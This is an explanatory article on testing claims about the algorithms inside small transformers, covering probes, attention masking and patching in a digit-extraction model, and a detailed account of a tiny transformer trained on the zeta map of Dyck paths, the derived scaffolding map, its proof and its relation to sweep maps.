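where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient 255/16 rounds down to 15, and the answer is 15.

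The model is a 10-layer decoder-only transformer, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Its vectors have 384 entries. Darade and Thorat trained it from three seeds and tested it on combinations of N and B withheld from training. Average accuracy was 99.83%.

The formula suggests an algorithm that computes B^D, divides N by it, rounds down, and takes the remainder on division by B. In the test prompts D comes after N and B, so the position holding D can collect all three numbers and would be a natural place for the first steps. The probes seemed to confirm this, predicting B^D at the D position with an R² of 1.00 at layer 0 (the first layer) and the quotient with 0.96 at layer 2. The final answer was easiest to predict near the end of the network, at the position that outputs the second digit, where R² was 0.94. A linear map applied directly to N, B and D did much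 worse, with an R² of 0.25 for B^D, 0.50 for the quotient and 0.33 for the answer.

Results from the untrained networks weaken this evidence. At layer 0, training closed 98% of the gap between the initial R² for B^D and a perfect score, but for the quotient at the D position it never closed more than about a third of the gap on average. The quotient's R² of 0.96 at layer 2 after training therefore implies that the untrained networks were already above 0.9 there. The data also made B^D easy to predict. Each seed's probing data covered only ten bases, which allow at most 58 combinations of B and D, and the same combinations could appear in both the fitting and the testing examples. If their vectors differ enough, a linear map with 384 inputs can give each combination its own value even if the model never calculates a power.

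Darade and Thorat next masked attention from the output positions to the D position and left everything else unchanged. They masked a growing range of layers, starting once from the bottom and once from the top:

| Masked layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| 0–9 | 32.06% |

The output positions evidently depend on the D position, mostly in the early layers. Extending the mask from layers 2–9 to layers 1–9 lowers accuracy by 56 percentage points. Layer 1 reads what layer 0 wrote at the D position, but the quotient is easiest to decode two layers later. This doesn't fit the staged algorithm well, but it doesn't refute it either, because probes could already extract the quotient quite well from the early vectors. Masking shows in which layers the model depends on attention to the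 D position, but not what information it reads there.

Darade and Thorat used patching to answer that question. In every layer, they replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the D position with those from a donor input. They left the D position's own vector and all other routes unchanged. Each test input had three donors, one differing from it only in N, one only in B and one only in D, and each donor had a different answer from the test input.

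Take 255, 16 and 1 as the original input. If the D position passed on the quotient, each of the donors below should change the answer. The last two columns give the results over all tested inputs:

| Donor (N, B, D) | Rounded quotient | Original answer kept | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 16, 1) | 6 instead of 15 | 100% | 0% |
| (255, 10, 1) | 25 instead of 15 | 100% | 0% |
| (255, 16, 2) | 0 instead of 15 | 0% | 99.84% |

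The output positions therefore take D from this route, but not the quotient or B^D. A linear map can extract the quotient and B^D from the D position, but neither affects the answer by this path. When Darade and Thorat patched layer 1 alone, with donors that differed in D, the model gave the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases and the original answer in 25.11%. The rate for the donor's answer ranged from 43% to 81% across seeds, so other layers also pass on D.

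The three numbers might still be combined somewhere else before the output. To check, Darade and Thorat worked backwards from the output positions. They kept a route between two positions if masking it at first lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points and masking it in further layers lowered accuracy more. The routes they kept were 28% of those possible, and with all others masked, the model reached 93.40% accuracy on test data. The three seeds had 17 of 18 routes in common. These form largely separate paths for N, B and D, which join only at the output. Darade and Thorat repeated the search with nine threshold settings for each seed and found no stable route that combined the numbers earlier.

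The search finds a nearly sufficient set of routes, but a smaller or different set might also be nearly sufficient. Darade and Thorat also did not work out what the output positions do with N, B and D. The model may well divide and take a remainder there. They conclude that the tested route does not carry the intermediate results, and they say explicitly that the model could still use the formula. The paper's title is easier to misread than this conclusion, because "computed" there means used in forming the answer.

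### The order of tests

Each test in this case would have been misleading alone. Someone who stopped after the probes would have announced the staged algorithm, and someone who stopped after masking would not have known what the D position sends. A claim that a model works by a particular algorithm needs roughly the following sequence:

1. Measure accuracy on inputs withheld from training. If the model often fails, there may be no single algorithm to find.
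2. Write the algorithm down with its intermediate quantities, and state at which position and layer each should appear and where it should go next. An attention map is most useful here.
3. Probe for those quantities, and compare the results with an untrained network and with a linear map from the raw input. A quantity that no probe finds may still be there in a nonlinear form, so a failed probe is a warning rather than a refutation.
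4. Ablate the routes that the algorithm needs, in more than one way, and also some that it doesn't need. If both do equal damage, the test has not singled out the algorithm's routes.
5. Patch those routes with donors that differ in one factor. The algorithm must predict the new answer, including the cases where the answer should stay the same.
6. Keep only the proposed parts and disable the rest. Then repeat the main tests on fresh inputs and other seeds.

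Heimersheim and Nanda similarly distinguish exploring, which involves patching single components and varying the input narrowly, from confirming, which involves changing many components at once over a wide range of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a demanding check to the last step by replacing the proposed part with a simpler mechanism to see whether the behaviour survives. Even if it does, a second algorithm might pass the same tests.

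## A small transformer trained on the zeta map

The zeta map reorders the letters of a Dyck word according to how far the path is from the diagonal at each step. Readers need the zeta map's definition and a few quantities that combinatorialists compute from Dyck paths to judge Huang and colleagues' interpretation of their model's attention maps.

### Levels, area, dinv and bounce

Each 1 in a Dyck word is an up-step and each 0 is a down-step. The level ℓᵢ is the number of ones minus the number of zeros among the first i letters, so ℓ₀ = 0. The level never drops below 0. On the grid, where up-steps go north and down-steps go east, it measures how far the path is from the diagonal. A peak is an up-step followed immediately by a down-step.

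The area sequence (a₁, …, aₙ) lists the level just before each up-step. On the grid, aᵢ is the number of whole cells between the path and the diagonal in the i-th row from the bottom. The sequence starts with 0, never increases by more than 1 from one entry to the next, and determines the word.

Three statistics (whole numbers computed from a path) matter here:

- The area is the sum of the area sequence.
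- The dinv, short for "diagonal inversions", is the number of pairs i < j with aᵢ = aⱼ or aᵢ = aⱼ + 1.
- The bounce comes from an imaginary ball that leaves (0,0) heading north. When it reaches the start of an east step of the path, it turns east and rolls to the diagonal, where it turns north again, and so on up to (n,n). If it meets the diagonal on the way at (j₁, j₁), …, (jₖ, jₖ), the bounce is (n − j₁) + … + (n − jₖ).

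These are the values for the five Dyck words with n = 3, together with their images under the zeta map:

| Word | Area sequence | Area | Dinv | Bounce | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111000 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 101010 |
| 110100 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 101100 |
| 110010 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 110100 |
| 101100 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 110010 |
| 101010 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 111000 |

In every row, the dinv of the word equals the area of its image, and the area of the word equals the bounce of its image.

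### Two formulas for one polynomial

The q,t-Catalan number Cₙ(q,t) is a polynomial in two variables that Garsia and Haiman introduced in 1996. It records the dimensions of the pieces of a certain algebraic space, and setting q = t = 1 gives the number of Dyck words. Haglund and Haiman independently found ways to compute it from Dyck paths:

Cₙ(q,t) = Σ q^area(w) t^bounce(w) = Σ q^dinv(w) t^area(w)

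where both sums run over all Dyck words w with n ones. For n = 3, both give q³ + q²t + qt + qt² + t³, but the terms come from different words. The term q²t belongs to 110100 in the first sum and to 110010 in the second.

When two sums over the same objects always agree, combinatorialists look for a bijection, a one-to-one correspondence that matches each object in one sum with an object in the other. *Dinv, Area, and Bounce for ~k-Dyck Paths* (Xin and Zhang, 2020) explains that the zeta map is such a bijection, turning (dinv, area) into (area, bounce).

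The algebraic definition implies that Cₙ(q,t) = Cₙ(t,q), so as many words have area 5 and bounce 2 as have area 2 and bounce 5, but nobody has found a general rule that pairs them up. *An area-bounce exchanging bijection on a large subset of Dyck paths* (2024) gives such a rule for some of the words. Huang and colleagues hope to find a general rule with machine learning, and they practiced on the zeta map because it is already known. Training data for the open problem is much harder to create. For n = 8, the number of bijections that swap area and dinv has 435 digits, and most of them presumably follow no rule worth knowing. Equally many bijections turn (dinv, area) into (area, bounce), since both counts depend only on the coefficients of Cₙ(q,t), so the statistics alone don't determine the zeta map, and the model had to learn it from input-output pairs.

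### The algorithm and a worked example

Haglund's version of the zeta map scans the area sequence from left to right once for each k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to one more than the largest entry. On each pass, it writes a 0 for each entry equal to k − 1 and a 1 for each entry equal to k.

Huang and colleagues use the example w = 1110101100011000. Its levels are 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and its area sequence is (0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 1, 2), so its area is 13. Its dinv is 11, which counts seven pairs of equal entries (six among the four 2s and one between the two 1s) and four pairs in which the earlier entry is larger by 1 (three pair a 2 with the second 1, and one pairs the 3 with the last 2).

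| k | Entries equal to k − 1 or k, in order | Letters written |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 011 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 011101 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 00010 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |

The image is 1011011101000100. Its area sequence is (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 1), which sums to 11, the dinv of w. The ball meets the diagonal at (1,1), (3,3) and (7,7), so the bounce is 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, the area of w.

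The same thing happens for every word. An entry can exceed its predecessor by at most 1, so the first entry equal to k − 1 comes before any entry equal to k, and every round after the first begins with a 0. The ball therefore turns east exactly where one round ends and the next begins, so it meets the diagonal for the kth time at (j, j), where j is the number of entries smaller than k. The other n − j entries are at least k. In the example, seven entries are at least 1, five are at least 2 and one is at least 3. An entry equal to a is counted a times, so the counts add up to the area of w.

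The cells that make up the area of the image correspond to the pairs that dinv counts in the area sequence of w. The cells between the ball's route and the diagonal correspond to pairs of equal entries, and those between the path and the ball's route correspond to pairs in which a k comes before a k − 1.

### The sweep map and SageMath's reversed version

Huang and colleagues produced their training pairs with SageMath, a free mathematics program. According to its documentation page *Dyck words*, by Hansen, Drake and colleagues, SageMath's zeta map function returns Haglund's word read backwards with the 0s and 1s swapped. For w it returns 1101110100010010 instead of 1011011101000100. SageMath also starts the ball at (n,n) instead of (0,0), so it still gives a bounce of 13. Someone who used SageMath's word with Haglund's starting point would get a bounce of 9 and might think the function was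 wrong.

The sweep map reaches the same result without an area sequence. In the version that Armstrong-Williams, Hirst and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning and AI in Combinatorics Research*, give, one labels every letter with its level, goes through the word from right to left copying the letters at the highest level, and repeats this for each lower level down to 0. For w this gives

1 | 10111 | 010001 | 001 | 0

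with a bar at each change of level. It is SageMath's word. The two methods always agree, because an up-step that leaves level k has a matching down-step that returns to level k, and no step between them ends at that level. Sorting the down-steps that end at level k therefore gives the same order as sorting the entries k of the area sequence.

The literature disagrees about which direction of the map is zeta and which is its inverse, as Huang and colleagues note in the 2026 conference version of their paper. In their first paper, from November 2025, the statistics are swapped relative to their May 2026 paper. They also describe sweep maps as versions of the inverse, although the sweep above computes the map in their training data.

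The reversal affects which attention patterns to expect. Haglund's output starts with the lowest levels of the input path and SageMath's starts with the highest, so a model trained on SageMath's words should need information from the top of the path first.

### Training and shrinking the model

Huang and colleagues began in 2025 with transformers that had four encoder layers, four decoder layers and eight heads per layer. These reached about 99% accuracy for every n from 11 to 16, or above 99% according to the May 2026 paper. The researchers then tried one to four layers and one to eight heads, sometimes leaving out the encoder or the decoder. Accuracy stayed close to perfect in almost every case.

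Because the task was so easy, the researchers could make the model very small. They hypothesized that a tiny model that still solves the task must use a simple algorithm, which might be visible in its attention maps. Their model, the Minimal Dyck Transformer, has one encoder layer, one decoder layer and a single head in each attention step. They trained it on the words with n = 13. The 2025 paper and the later slides report 100% accuracy across different seeds, while the May 2026 paper reports "perfect or near-perfect" accuracy.

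Huang and colleagues give the model's size as 339,716 parameters (learned numbers) in the main text of the May 2026 paper and as about 366,000 in its appendix. The difference comes from the two tables of position vectors, one for the encoder and one for the decoder. Each table holds 128 numbers per position. With 27 positions per table, the described design has exactly 339,716 parameters. With 128 positions, the maximum length in the appendix, it has 365,572. Twenty-seven positions fit 26 letters and one marker, so the input probably has 27 positions rather than 28. A model with tables this short could not take a word with n = 14.

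The 100% accuracy shows that the model reproduces its training data, but not how it would do on Dyck words it had never seen, because the researchers appear to have held no words back for testing. Huang and colleagues state in their slides of July 2026 that they trained the small model on all 742,900 words with n = 13, and neither the slides nor the papers describe a separate test set. By contrast, *From Explicit Algorithm Extraction to Sparse Search* (Huang, 2026) describes a project on elliptic curves that used 2 million curves for training and 10,000 others for testing.

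The model is too small to store an arbitrary table of the zeta map's size, even if training could use every bit of its parameters. An arbitrary one-to-one map on 742,900 words takes about 13.4 million bits to write down (the base-2 logarithm of 742,900 factorial), while the whole model occupies about 10.9 million bits at the usual 32 bits per parameter. Its perfect score must therefore depend on some regularity in the zeta map. The model could have learned a single general rule or a patchwork of partial rules with memorised exceptions, and a test on withheld words would have helped to distinguish the two.

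### Three patterns in the cross-attention

Huang and colleagues printed the growing cross-attention map as the decoder generated each output word. The row labeled with an output letter shows where the decoder attended after receiving that letter, when predicting the next one. The start marker's row therefore shows where it attended when predicting the first output letter. Because the decoder has only one layer, each new letter depends only on the newest row of the map.

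They describe three patterns:

1. In the first output steps, attention concentrates on the input positions with the highest levels.
2. The columns of the up-steps stay empty throughout.
3. In many examples, attention then shifts to the right. After a down-step at position i it often moves to position i + 1, if this is also a down-step. Its level is lower by 1. Over many output steps, these shifts make a triangular shape in the map.

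The first two patterns are consistent only if "highest" means the highest down-steps, since a path always reaches its highest level with an up-step. In w, the only letter at level 4 is the up-step at position 8. The highest down-step is next to it, at position 9 and level 3, and the shift would continue from there to positions 10 and 11. Huang likewise describes the first pattern as attention to right steps (down-steps) at the corners furthest from the diagonal.

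The May 2026 paper shows more attention maps for a batch of random words, so the patterns do not depend on one well-chosen example. But Huang and colleagues do not report what share of the attention goes to the up-steps or how often the triangular shift occurs. They write that up-steps receive no cross-attention, but in their July slides they use the safer wording "essentially no", since softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

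The decoder's design makes the first pattern more informative than attention maps usually are. Before the first output letter, the decoder has received only the start marker, so its query is the same vector for every input word. Any difference in attention must come from the keys, which the model computes from the encoder's vectors. If the same query picks out the highest down-steps in word after word, those keys must reflect the levels. The encoder must supply this information, because the vectors entering it don't determine the level. For example, 1110… and 1010… both have a 0 at position 4 and so have identical input vectors there, but the level is 2 in the first word and 0 in the second.

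The same design limits what the third pattern can mean. The decoder's single layer attends first to the output written so far and then to the input, so a later step can use what an earlier step collected from the input only through the letter that the earlier step wrote. At each step, the model must work out where to look next from the output letters and the encoder's vectors. It cannot store a pointer between steps, even though the shift to the right looks like one moving along the word.

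Huang and colleagues also looked at the encoder, whose attention maps have a block-like structure. They attribute this to neighbouring positions having similar position vectors, which leaves most of the remaining variation in attention to depend on whether a letter is 0 or 1. The block structure does not show how the encoder computes a level, and they concentrated on the cross-attention, where the pattern was clearer.

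In September 2025, Armstrong-Williams and colleagues thought that the model had learned a variant of the sweep map, partly because they already knew existing descriptions of the zeta map. Two months later Huang, Jackson and Lee, who had all worked on the project, derived a different procedure, the scaffolding map, from the same attention patterns. They concluded that the model wasn't performing a sweep because the patterns had empty columns, whereas a sweep copies every letter, including the up-steps.

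### Masking the up-steps

To test the second pattern, Huang and colleagues blocked the decoder's attention to every up-step at every output step by masking the scores before the softmax. They then compared the first k letters of the output with those of the correct word, for each k. Accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points even when they compared all 26 letters.

An earlier account of this experiment, by Armstrong-Williams and colleagues in September 2025, reported a more modest result. Accuracy without the up-steps was nearly 100% for about the first 15 letters, and the account gave no figure for the rest. The later result may come from a different trained model, but none of the accounts says so.

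The result supports the claim that the decoder hardly needs to read up-steps directly. It also adds to the evidence from the attention maps, which leave out the values. However, if the 1.5% loss in accuracy applied evenly to the whole dataset, the model would need some attention to up-steps to get about 11,000 words right.

It is less clear that this singles out an algorithm. The positions of the down-steps determine the whole word, because every other position must hold an up-step, so a decoder that reads only down-steps loses no information, whatever method it uses. One useful comparison would be between masking some of the down-steps that the proposed algorithm needs at a given moment and masking an equal number that it does not need. Huang and colleagues report only the mask on up-steps.

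The mask also leaves the encoder untouched, so the down-steps may already contain whatever the decoder needs from the up-steps.

### What the down-steps contain

In the May 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues consider whether the encoder might have collected information about the up-steps and stored it at the down-steps. They write that their tests, the mask and a linear probe for the levels, show this "is not the case". The mask cannot settle the question, because it would be just as harmless if the down-steps held everything the decoder needed to know about the up-steps. The probe result, if anything, suggests that the encoder did store this information there.

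The probe predicts the level at each position from the encoder's vector there, with 84% accuracy. The paper gives no baseline, but always guessing the most common level for each combination of letter and position would be right 58.9% of the time over all Dyck words with n = 13. This figure is the same for up-steps and down-steps, because reading the words backwards exchanges the two.

If the reported 84% is an average over all the letters of typical words, the down-steps' vectors must contain information about other positions. If they contained only each down-step's own letter and position, the probe could be right for at most 58.9% of down-steps. Half the letters in every word are down-steps, so even with a perfect score on the up-steps, the probe's overall accuracy would be at most 79.5%.

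The level itself summarizes the up-steps, because a down-step at position i and level ℓ has exactly (i + ℓ)/2 up-steps before it. At position 10 of w, for example, the level is 2 and six up-steps come before it. Huang and colleagues give a two-stage account in which the encoder computes levels and the decoder uses them to determine where to attend. This account therefore requires the kind of summary that they say does not exist.

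Their other reports are closer to this conclusion. In September 2025, Armstrong-Williams and colleagues stated that the encoder's vectors for down-steps retain information about preceding steps, "as confirmed by probing". The July 2026 slides include a second probe, which predicts the level of an earlier position from the vector at a later one. Huang and colleagues conclude from this probe that the vectors carry some memory of preceding positions.

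Perhaps the denial means only that the encoder does not copy the level and direction of each individual up-step. It may also be that the up-steps' own positions provide no information. The level equals i minus twice the number of down-steps so far, so the encoder could find it by counting down-steps alone. Masking the encoder's attention from down-steps to up-steps would test this directly, but none of the reports includes that experiment.

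The probe is 84% accurate, so it gets about four of the 26 levels in a word wrong, yet the model writes the whole output correctly. The decoder therefore cannot depend on the levels in exactly the form that the probe extracts. It may combine the vectors nonlinearly, or it may only need to know which of two positions is higher. Huang and colleagues report that the wrong predictions are mostly close to the true level, and they take the imperfect result as a sign that the model runs only an approximate version of their algorithm. The figure may also depend on how they fitted the probe, since Armstrong-Williams and colleagues had obtained 98% with logistic regression, another linear method, and none of the accounts explains the difference.

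Even a perfect probe would not show whether the decoder uses the levels, but activation patching could test this. For example, one could take two input words, one beginning with 1110 and the other with 1010, and replace the encoder's vector at position 4 of the first with the one from the second. The letter and the position are the same, but the level changes from 2 to 0. If the decoder chooses positions by level, it should no longer attend to position 4 at the original steps, but later, when it reaches the lowest levels. If neither the attention nor the output changed for this and many similar pairs, the vectors would contain the levels but the decoder would not be using them.

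## The scaffolding map, its proof and its distance from the model

Huang and colleagues turned the attention patterns of their small model into a procedure that starts at the peaks of a Dyck path and works down one level at a time. They call it the scaffolding map because they picture the up-steps as only building the levels, and agents as then moving along this scaffold and collecting letters. They proved that it computes the zeta map, in SageMath's reversed form, for Dyck words of every length. The evidence that the model itself works this way is much weaker.

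### Walking down from the peaks

An agent is a marker that sits on one position of the word. For a Dyck word with 2n letters, the procedure that Huang and colleagues define runs as follows:

1. Find the level of every peak (an up-step just before a down-step), and let k be the highest of these levels. There are no agents yet.
2. Put the positions of all agents, and of all peaks at level k, into a queue.
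3. Go through the queue from the largest position to the smallest and write down the letter at each.
4. Move every agent by one position. An agent on a down-step moves right if the next letter is also a down-step. An agent on an up-step moves left if the previous letter is also an up-step. Remove any agent that cannot move.
5. For each peak at level k, place a new agent on the down-step to its right. Place another on the position to its left if that holds an up-step.
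6. Lower k by 1 and return to step 2, unless the output already has 2n letters.

The word w = 1110101100011000 from the previous section has a peak at position 8, on level 4, and peaks at positions 3, 5 and 13, on level 3.

| k | Queue | Letters written | What the agents do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 | New agents start at 9 and 7 |
| 3 | 13, 9, 7, 5, 3 | 10111 | 9 moves to 10, and 7 drops out; new agents start at 14, 12, 6, 4 and 2 |
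| 2 | 14, 12, 10, 6, 4, 2 | 010001 | 14 moves to 15, 10 to 11 and 2 to 1; 12, 6 and 4 drop out |
| 1 | 15, 11, 1 | 001 | 15 moves to 16; 11 and 1 drop out |
| 0 | 16 | 0 | The output is complete |

The peak at position 5 sends out only one agent because position 4 holds a down-step. The letters join to form 1101110100010010, the word that SageMath returns for w.

### Why the output is the reversed zeta map

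The proof first shows that the queue for level k contains exactly the positions whose level is k, then compares these queues with the area sequence.

Every Dyck word splits into blocks, each with a run of up-steps, then a run of down-steps, and a single peak. For w the blocks are 1110, 10, 11000 and 11000. If a block's peak is at position j and has level p, then the up-step at position j − d and the down-step at position j + d both have level p − d, as long as they belong to that block, a property called the symmetry of the peaks. The two agents from this peak reach those positions d rounds after the peak was in the queue, when the current level is also p − d. Every position therefore enters a queue exactly once, in the round for its own level.

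For the second part, Huang and colleagues attach one row of the area sequence to each position. If an up-step at level k is the rth up-step of the word, its row has the entry aᵣ = k − 1, since the area sequence records the level just before each up-step. From a down-step at level k, they slide down parallel to the diagonal until they meet an up-step, and they attach that up-step's row, whose entry is aᵣ = k. For instance, position 10 of w is a down-step at level 2. The slide leads to position 7, the fifth up-step, and a₅ = 2.

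Haglund's procedure, read backwards with the letters swapped, also works from the top down. In the round for k, it goes through the area sequence from right to left, writing a 0 for each entry k and a 1 for each entry k − 1. The scaffolding map writes a 0 for each down-step at level k and a 1 for each up-step at level k. These steps correspond to the same entries, so in each round the two procedures write the same number of 0s and the same number of 1s.

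The letters also come in the same order. Up-steps are in the order of their rows. A down-step at level k stands further right than the up-step that gave it its row, but between the two the path stays above level k, so no other position in the queue lies between them. Replacing each down-step by its up-step therefore leaves the order of the queue unchanged. In the round for k = 2, the queue of w gives:

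| Position | 14 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Entry of the area sequence | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The rows follow the area sequence 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 1, 2 from right to left, omitting only those whose entries are neither 1 nor 2. The same holds in every round, so the two outputs agree. The published proof matches the entries in this way but leaves the reader to check the order and whether the queues are complete.

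The first paper by Huang and colleagues numbers the levels one place too late, so each position gets the level before its step instead of after it. The algorithm still works because it uses levels only to decide when each peak joins the queue, and the error lowers all the peaks by the same amount.

### How much of it is new

The scaffolding map closely resembles an older procedure. *Sweep maps* (Armstrong, Loehr and Warrington, 2014) defined a family of maps that sort the steps of a lattice path by level. The sweep in the previous section is the member of this family in which a north step raises the level by 1 and an east step lowers it by 1.

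That sweep takes the positions at level k from right to left, and the first part of the proof shows that the scaffolding queue does the same. The two procedures therefore produce the same word by copying the same positions in the same order. They differ in how they find the positions. A sweep needs the level of every step, whereas the scaffolding map needs only the levels of the peaks, four out of sixteen in w, and its agents reach the other positions by walking. Huang and colleagues call the map "reminiscent of" sweep maps and say the main difference is that it uses the symmetry in the peaks.

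The scaffolding map offers another way to see the zeta map, in addition to the several that already existed. Armstrong and colleagues showed that many published algorithms were sweep maps, or inverses of sweep maps, in different forms. The walk does not make the computation noticeably faster, since a program can compute all the levels of a word in one pass, put each position on a list for its level, and then read out the lists.

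In their July 2026 slides, Huang and colleagues call the scaffolding map, to their knowledge, the first new sequential-output algorithm found by interpreting a neural network. It copies the same steps as a sweep and differs only in how it locates them, so whether it is new depends on whether that difference counts. A second claim is harder to defend. In March 2026, Huang described the map as, to the best of the team's knowledge, the first algorithmic account of the zeta map that does not rely directly on the area sequence. But a sweep doesn't use the area sequence either, and in *Sweeping up Zeta* (2015), Thomas and Williams had already defined the zeta map as a variant of the sweep map, for a larger class of paths.

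### From the theorem back to the model

The proof is about words, levels and rows, and it would be just as valid if the attention patterns had been an accident of one training run. Huang likewise calls the algorithm's validity "entirely mathematical" and machine learning only an aid to discovery. Because the proof doesn't depend on the model, it doesn't show that the model uses the algorithm. Showing that requires comparing the algorithm's steps with the model's, and they differ in several ways.

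The most obvious mismatch concerns the up-steps. Half the positions in the queues are up-steps, and each 1 in the output is a copy of one of them, but the model's cross-attention puts very little weight on up-steps, and masking them does little harm. The mismatch begins with the first letter of the output. For w, the algorithm reads position 8, an up-step, while the pattern Huang and colleagues describe would put the attention on the highest down-step, at position 9.

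Huang and colleagues ruled out a sweep because the columns of the up-steps are empty. The scaffolding map copies the same up-steps at the same moments, so the empty columns count equally against it. In their first paper, they explain that the 0s are enough to reconstruct all the levels and letters. That is true of a Dyck word, but the procedure they state does not reconstruct them.

A procedure that does is not hard to find. In the round for level k, go from right to left through the down-steps at level k and at level k − 1. Write a 0 for each one at level k. Each one at level k − 1 stands for a 1, which has to wait until just before the next down-step at level k − 1, or until the end of the round. For w, starting one level above the highest down-step, this gives:

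| k | Down-steps read | Letters written |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 14, 10, 9, 6, 4 | 10111 |
| 2 | 15, 14, 11, 10, 6, 4 | 010001 |
| 1 | 16, 15, 11 | 001 |
| 0 | 16 | 0 |

It works for every Dyck word. Each down-step at level k − 1 closes a stretch of path that began with an up-step to level k. In the right-to-left reading, all the down-steps at level k that follow lie inside this stretch. They come before the up-step, so the 1 comes after their 0s.

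There are now three correct procedures for the same map. Haglund's uses only the levels before the up-steps, the scaffolding map reads both kinds of step, and the third reads only down-steps. The third fits the empty columns better and starts at position 9, where the model's attention should be. It also moves right along a run of down-steps, reading position 9 in the first two rounds, position 10 in the second and third, and position 11 in the third and fourth. The reported patterns are therefore compatible with a procedure other than the one in the theorem, although this does not show that the model uses the third procedure.

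Another difficulty is that the scaffolding map keeps a list of agents from one round to the next and computes each new position from the old one. A decoder with one layer cannot store such a list, as the previous section explained. If it instead looked up positions by level at every step, its attention would still appear to move from 9 to 10 to 11, because the levels fall by 1 along a run of down-steps. The agents' walk from old positions to new ones distinguishes the scaffolding map from a sweep, but a series of fresh lookups could also produce the triangular pattern in the attention maps.

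The theorem also holds for every n, whereas Huang and colleagues trained the small model only on n = 13, or words of 26 letters, so training never used any position vectors for longer words. A model of this kind could rely on facts that are true only for 26 letters, such as that the level at position i never exceeds 26 − i. The mathematicians generalized to all n themselves and justified this with a proof about the algorithm, rather than one about the model, which would have to start from the model's weights.

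The queues give one position for each output letter (for w, these are 8, 13, 9, 7, 5, 3, 14 and so on). Researchers could test most of these questions directly by measuring, over many words, how much of the attention falls on that position when the model writes each letter, but none of the published accounts reports this experiment. They would need to compare the result with the attention on the other down-steps at the same level, since a model that found the right level but did not follow the order of the queue would spread its attention over all of them. They would also need to compare it with the attention on the positions given by rival procedures. When the model writes the second letter for w, for example, the scaffolding map gives position 13 and the down-step procedure gives position 14.

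Before running this test, Huang and colleagues would have to say what the model should attend to when the queue specifies an up-step. Without that rule, the scaffolding map gives no usable prediction for the 1s, which make up half of the output. The attention patterns, the mask and the probe make it plausible that the model's computation is based on levels, but they don't show that it uses the scaffolding map rather than another level-based method.

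Huang and colleagues make weaker claims about the model than about the algorithm. They suggest that longer training might make the model's "fuzzy" version of the map cleaner, and they warn that larger models may use complicated algorithms. A fuzzy version could follow the queue on most words but not on the rest, or it could follow some other rule with similar attention. The step-by-step comparison would help to distinguish these cases.

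### A bijection that swaps area and dinv

The zeta map was practice for the open problem of finding a natural bijection on Dyck words that exchanges area and dinv. *Lattice Points and Rational q-Catalan Numbers* (2024) explains that the known proof that Cₙ(q,t) = Cₙ(t,q) does not supply such a bijection because it is recursive. Finding a bijection that exchanges area and bounce is an equivalent problem. If a bijection exchanges area and dinv, then applying the inverse of the zeta map, that bijection, and the zeta map, in that order, exchanges area and bounce.

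The method that produced the scaffolding map began with input words and their correct outputs, but nobody has the outputs for the open problem. Area and dinv narrow down the possible outputs, but not far enough. Suppose c words have area i and dinv j. By the symmetry, c words also have area j and dinv i, and there are c! ways to match the two groups. The number of swapping bijections is the product of these factorials over all pairs (i, j).

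For n = 4, no two of the 14 words have the same area and dinv, so there is exactly one bijection. For n = 5, the area sequences 0, 1, 2, 2, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 both have area 5 and dinv 3, so there is more than one. By n = 8, the product has the 435 digits mentioned in the previous section. The data are therefore unambiguous only at sizes much too small for training.

In their slides, Huang and colleagues consider building one of these bijections greedily, training a transformer on it and interpreting the result. But if the chosen bijection follows no simple rule, even an accurate model of it will contain no short algorithm to find. They also mention evolutionary search, where a small change to a candidate can abruptly alter its score, and reinforcement learning, which in their experience is good at swapping the statistics but bad at keeping the map one-to-one.

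Partial results could provide some real pairs for training a transformer. In *A Combinatorial Approach to the Symmetry of q,t-Catalan Numbers* (2016), Lee, Li and Loehr gave explicit swaps on certain families of Dyck paths. Hawkes (2026), in *An involution on Dyck paths in the region defc ≤ min(area, dinv)*, covers a larger region, with a swap for all words whose deficit (n(n − 1)/2 minus area minus dinv) is at most the smaller of area and dinv. A second construction covers all words with deficit at most 2n − 8. However, these pairs come from rules that are already known, and there would be no correct answers against which to check the transformer's outputs on the remaining words.

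*A Computational Obstruction to Swapping Area and Dinv* (Baek, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies maps that select items from the input word by a fixed finite rule, give each item a letter and a rank made of whole numbers, and sort the items once by rank. This class includes the zeta map and the scaffolding map, whose queues amount to a single sort of the positions by level. The paper proves that no map in the class swaps area and dinv on every Dyck word, so the missing bijection cannot belong to it.

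The argument applies a supposed swap to the words 1100, 110100, 11010100 and so on, each with one more 10 in the middle. These have areas 1, 2, 3, … and dinvs 0, 1, 3, …, and in each case only one word of the same length has the exchanged values. The swap must turn 1100 into 1010, and 110100 into 110010. Now count the up-steps before and after the first down-step of each forced output. The pairs are

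(1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2), (4, 2), (4, 3), …

The second number stays at 1 for two words, at 2 for three and at 3 for four, so the runs keep getting longer. Baek and colleagues show that, for any map that sorts only once, such pairs must form a finite collection of patterns, each built by repeatedly adding the same fixed steps. Pairs with ever longer runs do not fit into such a collection.

This does not rule out other kinds of bijection, including ones that sort repeatedly, but it limits how much of the scaffolding map can carry over. If a transformer learned a swap for one size and its attention seemed to go through the word level by level, a single sort by level could not be the general rule behind the swap.

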